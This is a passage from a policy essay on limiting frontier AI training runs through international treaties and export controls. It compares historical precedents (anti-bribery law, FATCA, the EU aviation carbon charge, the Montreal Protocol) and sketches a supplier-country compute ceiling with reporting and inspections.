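**Inspections and evidence.** The technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. This would be a great improvement on export rules, under which BIS alone holds the evidence. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN advisory brief, makes the related point that developers' own reports do not remove the need for outside checks. Smaller members would have less access, because the council would choose which of them to include in sensitive discussions.

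The treaty would work much better against small violators than large ones. If inspectors caught a company in Malaysia cheating, the council could order it to give up its chips, but the council could do nothing against China without China's vote, and the United States would have to act alone. It can already do that through BIS, though BIS was slow to act against Megaspeed.

**Durability.** The American rules can lapse for the length of a trade truce, while the treaty has no end date and requires twelve months' notice before a government can leave. The notice period is a real obstacle only to a government that cares about keeping its word.

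The MIRI draft would do little to ease Dutch concerns. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members but requires the council's consent for sales of chipmaking equipment, so ASML would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to send a machine to Samsung. The Netherlands could recommend changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore them. The Dutch parliament would at least have chosen to join the treaty, whereas it never agreed to the FDPR. An ally that wanted more say would have to win a seat on the council during the negotiations.

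### Delay, refusal and withdrawal

A treaty may come into force too late. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a FLOP ceiling, this was a numerical limit that each side had to measure from outside. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and the treaty did not come into force until 1990, though both countries said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

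Negotiators of an AI treaty would also face technical delays. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Meanwhile, developers would have a strong incentive to start their largest training runs before the treaty's ceiling took effect.

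Governments can shorten the wait by working on inspection before they agree on a limit. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws this lesson from nuclear arms control and proposes an exchange between verification experts. American and Soviet scientists did something like this in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and helped end the argument over the 150-kiloton limit. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing for similar preparations.

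A country's refusal to join a treaty is harder to work around. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Good verification would address that worry but not China's objection, which Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, describes as a refusal to accept permanent second place. The MIRI draft has this problem because each country would keep its existing models. The best ones are American, so a freeze would preserve the American lead.

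A US president would also need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify a formal treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests that the United States had helped to negotiate, and the ban has never come into force. In China, the difficulty would be enforcing the treaty after ratification. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that regulators there often lack the independence or power to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty.

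Even a working treaty can end. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

A government leaving the MIRI treaty would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment during the one-year notice period. A government leaving to train a bigger model would be unlikely to comply, and the treaty would have made that training easier, because the chips would already be inventoried and housed in large, well-connected buildings. After expelling the inspectors, it could finish a very large training run within months.

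Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Gathering the chips together also makes them easier for other countries to destroy, and Scher and colleagues count on that threat to deter a government from trying. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Dismantling the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But the world would lose the useful work the chips do, and Scher and colleagues are not convinced that the extra safety would justify that loss.

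## Can one country's rules abroad grow into a shared limit?

Governments could begin to limit training runs before they finish a treaty. The United States could start with its own rules on chips and then turn them into rules that other countries help to write and enforce. American laws on bribery and tax evasion and a European charge on flights all applied to foreign companies first and led to international agreements later. Members of the treaty that protects the ozone layer used their combined trade to pressure countries that stayed out.

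### Bribery: twenty years from law to treaty

In the 1970s American investigators found that hundreds of companies had made questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which became law on 19 December 1977, according to the Department of Justice's *Legislative History*. The act made bribing foreign officials a crime for American companies and for foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Most German and British competitors were still free to pay bribes and could deduct them from their taxes.

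After American companies complained about the law, the government kept it but rarely enforced it. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counts 40 cases in the first twenty years, with the ten largest fines averaging less than $10 million. While enforcement was weak, American diplomats tried to get other countries to pass similar laws. Talks at the UN broke down over Cold War politics and over whether every payment to apartheid South Africa should count as illicit. Trade negotiators said corruption was not a trade issue. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on an anti-bribery convention in December 1997, after corruption scandals in member countries and new research on the damage bribery does to poor countries.

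American prosecutors brought 428 cases over the next twenty years, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten were against foreign companies. Brewster argues that enforcement grew because other governments had now accepted the principle, so they stopped shielding their companies and began to send evidence. A 2002 American law against corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools, so the convention doesn't account for the whole increase.

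American cases abroad may have pushed other countries to act. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that jurisdictions that had experienced an American intervention were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery rules. This association may not be causal, because American prosecutors may have done best where the local police already wanted to help. Brewster notes that by 2014, well over half of the convention's members had never prosecuted one of their own citizens or companies for foreign bribery.

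The convention has given the rule some protection from changes in US policy. President Trump paused FCPA enforcement in February 2025, but bribery remained illegal (Arnold & Porter, *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement*, 2025). Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership. But Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe will uphold the norm without the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) covers the end of long-running investigations in Australia and Brazil and a guilty plea in an American case from 2013. By contrast, no other government has a version of the foreign direct product rule to keep enforcing if BIS suspends it.

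A domestic limit on training could create the same kind of pressure for a treaty. If Congress limited training runs in Texas, American developers would want their foreign competitors to face the same limit. But the United States got its bribery treaty only after twenty years of weak enforcement. Prosecutors could make up for some of that later by bringing more cases, but if nobody enforced a training limit for even one year, later enforcement could come too late.

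### Tax: a shared standard without the United States

In March 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who were hiding money abroad. The act required foreign banks to tell the American tax authority about their American customers. From July 2014, a bank that refused would lose 30% of the interest, dividends and certain other payments it received from the United States.

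Privacy laws at home stopped many banks from giving customers' data to a foreign government. In February 2012 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain worked out a solution with Washington in which each bank would report to its own country's tax authority, which would pass the data on. More than a hundred governments eventually reached agreements with Washington, most of which followed this pattern.

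Governments that were collecting account data for the United States under FATCA wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. The OECD approved the Common Reporting Standard in July 2014, and the first countries exchanged data in 2017. More than a hundred jurisdictions now take part, including China and Switzerland. The United States never joined, and it gives its FATCA partners less information than it gets from them.

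A shared rule can grow quickly even when the country that started it does not fully accept it. This worked for tax because Germany gains from Swiss bank data whether or not the United States takes part. A training limit without the United States would leave out about 72% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, so other countries would gain much less from it.

The reporting arrangement would suit data centres better. A Malaysian agency could inspect a site in Johor under Malaysian law and send the results to an international body, without American officials entering the building.

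### Flights: a retreat and a weaker rule

The European Union decided in 2008 to bring aviation into its carbon market from January 2012. Airlines would have to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from EU airports. The rule counted the whole journey, so an airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt would owe allowances for its emissions over Siberia. Airlines got most of the allowances free, and European airlines faced the same rule as foreign ones.

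The EU's highest court upheld the charge in December 2011. China then forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus said China was holding up orders for its aircraft. The US Congress prepared a law that would let the government bar American airlines from taking part too. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, worked on a global scheme.

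Countries had given ICAO this task in 1997, and it had achieved little in fifteen years. It agreed to develop a scheme in 2013 and adopted one in 2016, so the European pressure probably helped. But ICAO's scheme is much weaker than Europe's. Airlines have to offset the growth of their emissions above a baseline, largely by paying for cuts elsewhere, but their emissions are not capped. China stayed out of the voluntary phases before 2027.

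Here the first mover applied its rule to its own companies and won in court, but still had to retreat when two large countries threatened its trade. The same could happen to a training limit. If China responded by restricting rare earth exports, Washington and its allies might settle for a shared ceiling too high to restrict anyone.

### Ozone: no trade with outsiders

In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990, or export to them from 1993. Non-members could avoid the trade ban by showing that they kept to the same limits.

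China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

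The negotiators had several advantages. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling substitutes. Scientists could also catch cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. Other countries could not detect a forbidden training run by sampling the air.

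### How the chip rules compare

The four cases suggest some questions to ask about the American chip rules:

| | Did the first mover bind its own companies? | What do others gain by joining? | Can anyone check? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Yes, but with little enforcement before 1997 | Fairer competition and help with evidence | Partly, from company records | Large fines |
| Tax | Partly | Data on their own taxpayers | Yes, from bank records | Loss of 30% of certain payments |
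| Flights | Yes | Relief from the European charge | Yes, from fuel records | Fines and possible flight bans |
| Ozone | Partly, from 1978 | Trade, plus aid for poorer members | Yes, from trade data and air samples | Loss of trade |
| Chip rules, December 2026 | No | Chips, on terms Washington can change | Location partly, training hardly | Loss of chips and American technology |

The chip rules are strongest on the penalty, at least against companies that depend on American technology, and weakest on the first question, because the United States sets no limit on training by its own developers.

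Other countries gain access to chips by cooperating, but cooperation does not guarantee it. Malaysia's new permits, for example, did not keep it off the American licensing list.

Ansari points out that the controls also rely on officials being able to detect diversion and check what buyers do after a sale, but do not give them the means to do so.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries could then refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones. They would also refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries.

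The idea comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight doesn't meet ICAO standards, which gives other governments a strong reason to keep their inspectors competent. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which Hoffman and co-authors found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

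Certification could also require a country to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each would rather leave the cost to the others. Under this requirement, a country that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this would make the agreement harder to launch, and they warn that if one very large market left, others might follow.

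The sample standards would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the larger companies that train models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A regulator could still license a run of 10^27 FLOP, so to cap training, members would have to add a size above which regulators must refuse. A data centre with 900 H100s would fall below the chip threshold but could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so officials would depend heavily on the developer to declare the run.

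The import ban looks harder to enforce than the chip export ban. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Under this proposal, domestic regulators would inspect their own country's companies, because international inspectors could leak technical secrets. That is sensible for countries that broadly trust one another. But China would have to rely on an American regulator's account of what OpenAI was training, and the US on a Chinese regulator's account of what DeepSeek was training.

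### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement centered on the United States and its democratic allies, because they control most of the chip supply chain. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them.

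At first, the group could resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Such procedures would appeal to the Dutch government after its experience with the MATCH Act. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

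Sharing the benefits could weaken that threat, because a country that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe's options also include subsidised access to models, which would be safer because the supplier could switch it off. O'Keefe is unsure whether governments would regulate their own military AI or be strict with companies they saw as national champions.

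Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops a later version called the Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, only countries that met an international agency's safeguards could import large quantities of leading chips. Members would start with a register, which could cover much of the market with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits, followed by security features in the chips. Imports would depend on the agency's approval only in the final phase.

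Belfield expects the threat of losing supplies to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and stay competitive. This reasoning applies much less to a fixed ceiling on training compute, because an expelled country could keep training models above a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for years with a few thousand H100s it already had.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could close this gap. The chips would stop working unless they received regular updates under rules that a group of states could set. This hardware still needs substantial research.

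Belfield's case looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Belfield assumed that there was little smuggling and that better algorithms would not greatly reduce the compute a frontier model needs.

### A combined design, step by step

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan wanted to use their control of the supply chain to set a shared ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

The five would agree on a list of chips, memory and machines to control. They would probably need a new group, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing forum for such lists, works by consensus, includes Russia and leaves out Taiwan. CoCom operated without a treaty, so the new group could also start informally, which would avoid some of the arguments over Taiwan's status.

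BIS could adopt a common list under its existing powers. To make it last, Congress would have to stop BIS from suspending these controls without the group's agreement. The voting rules could make the plan unworkable. The United States could lose a vote on its own exports if any four members could change the list, but giving every member a veto would let the Netherlands block new controls on ASML's machines.

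Each member would attach the same conditions to every sale of a listed chip, including domestic sales. The chip's owner would have to report its location and announce any training run above 10^24 FLOP before it began. A joint office would keep the register, accredit auditors and share their findings with all members. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for export controls could later support international agreements, so BIS could try them on exports first.

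The reports would have to be frequent. A site in Johor with 5,000 H100s would reach the ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days at 40% utilisation, so a quarterly report could arrive after the run was over. A report after 30 days would show about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, half the ceiling, while inspectors still had time to visit. An operator could send false figures, so the office would also need auditors.

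BIS can put these conditions on exports, but not on chips that stay in the United States. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new statute would be harder to undo than an order. It should also give the joint office a clear right to see American licence data, which export law keeps confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest.

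All five legislatures would apply the ceiling at home by forbidding training above 10^25 FLOP on their territory. For the United States, this would be the biggest legal change. Export law already lets officials act quickly on finished models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person in the world. But that letter restricted who could receive the models, not how much compute an American company could use to train them.

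Congress could pass the ceiling as an ordinary law, which would not need the 67 Senate votes that a formal treaty requires. But Congress probably couldn't let the group change the American ceiling automatically. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding American law, partly because that would raise constitutional problems. An American agency would therefore have to adopt each new ceiling, and companies could challenge it in court. Updates are easier in the EU, where the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out.

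No country would want to be the only one with a ceiling. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. The United States has about 72% of the world's compute, so it would meet a two-thirds threshold for compute by itself. An 80% threshold would require partners with another 8%. China has about 10%, and all the other countries together have about 18%.

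The ceiling could still fail if the United States broke it. Taiwan could stop TSMC's shipments to Nvidia, and the Netherlands could stop supplying parts for ASML's machines, but both rely on the United States for their defence and would be very reluctant to use this penalty against it, though it works well against smaller countries.

**Extraterritorial rules would apply only to outsiders.** BIS would exempt trade between members from the foreign direct product rule. Buyers in other countries would need a licence, which members would normally refuse, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. As under the Montreal Protocol, an outsider could still trade if it accepted the same reports, inspections and ceiling as members. BIS could make most of these changes by regulation.

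If Malaysia joined, the operator in Johor could buy chips without US approval. It could not train models using more than 10^25 FLOP, but neither could its American competitors. If Malaysia lacked trained inspectors, the joint office could inspect the site on its behalf, as Trager and colleagues propose for smaller states.

This step would fail if Malaysia met the conditions and Washington still kept it out for unrelated reasons, because other governments would see little point in trying. It could also fail if members let countries in too easily, because chips would move freely inside the group and smugglers would need only one member with weak customs checks.

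### China inside or outside

Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency would be easier to set up, but its ceiling would not bind China, and Huawei's chips are already good enough for a training run above it. The members could agree to lift their ceiling if China exceeded it, but they might not be able to detect a run that small, so they could end the limit on suspicion alone.

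O'Keefe leaves open whether China would be a member, and acknowledges that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out. But Washington would find full membership hard to accept, because under the design above China could buy Nvidia's best chips and ASML's machines like any other member, and the controls that now hold back its chip industry would end.

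A more realistic version would leave China out of the supplier group but give it a separate agreement with the same ceiling. The suppliers would release a limited number of chips to monitored sites after each successful round of mutual inspections, and China could release rare earths on the same schedule. Washington would then risk losing those rare earths if it broke the agreement, a penalty that Taiwan and the Netherlands could hardly impose.

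Both governments would have to keep this exchange separate from their other disputes. If Washington could stop the chip deliveries over a tariff dispute, or Beijing could stop the rare earths over Taiwan, the limit on training would collapse even if every developer had kept to it.
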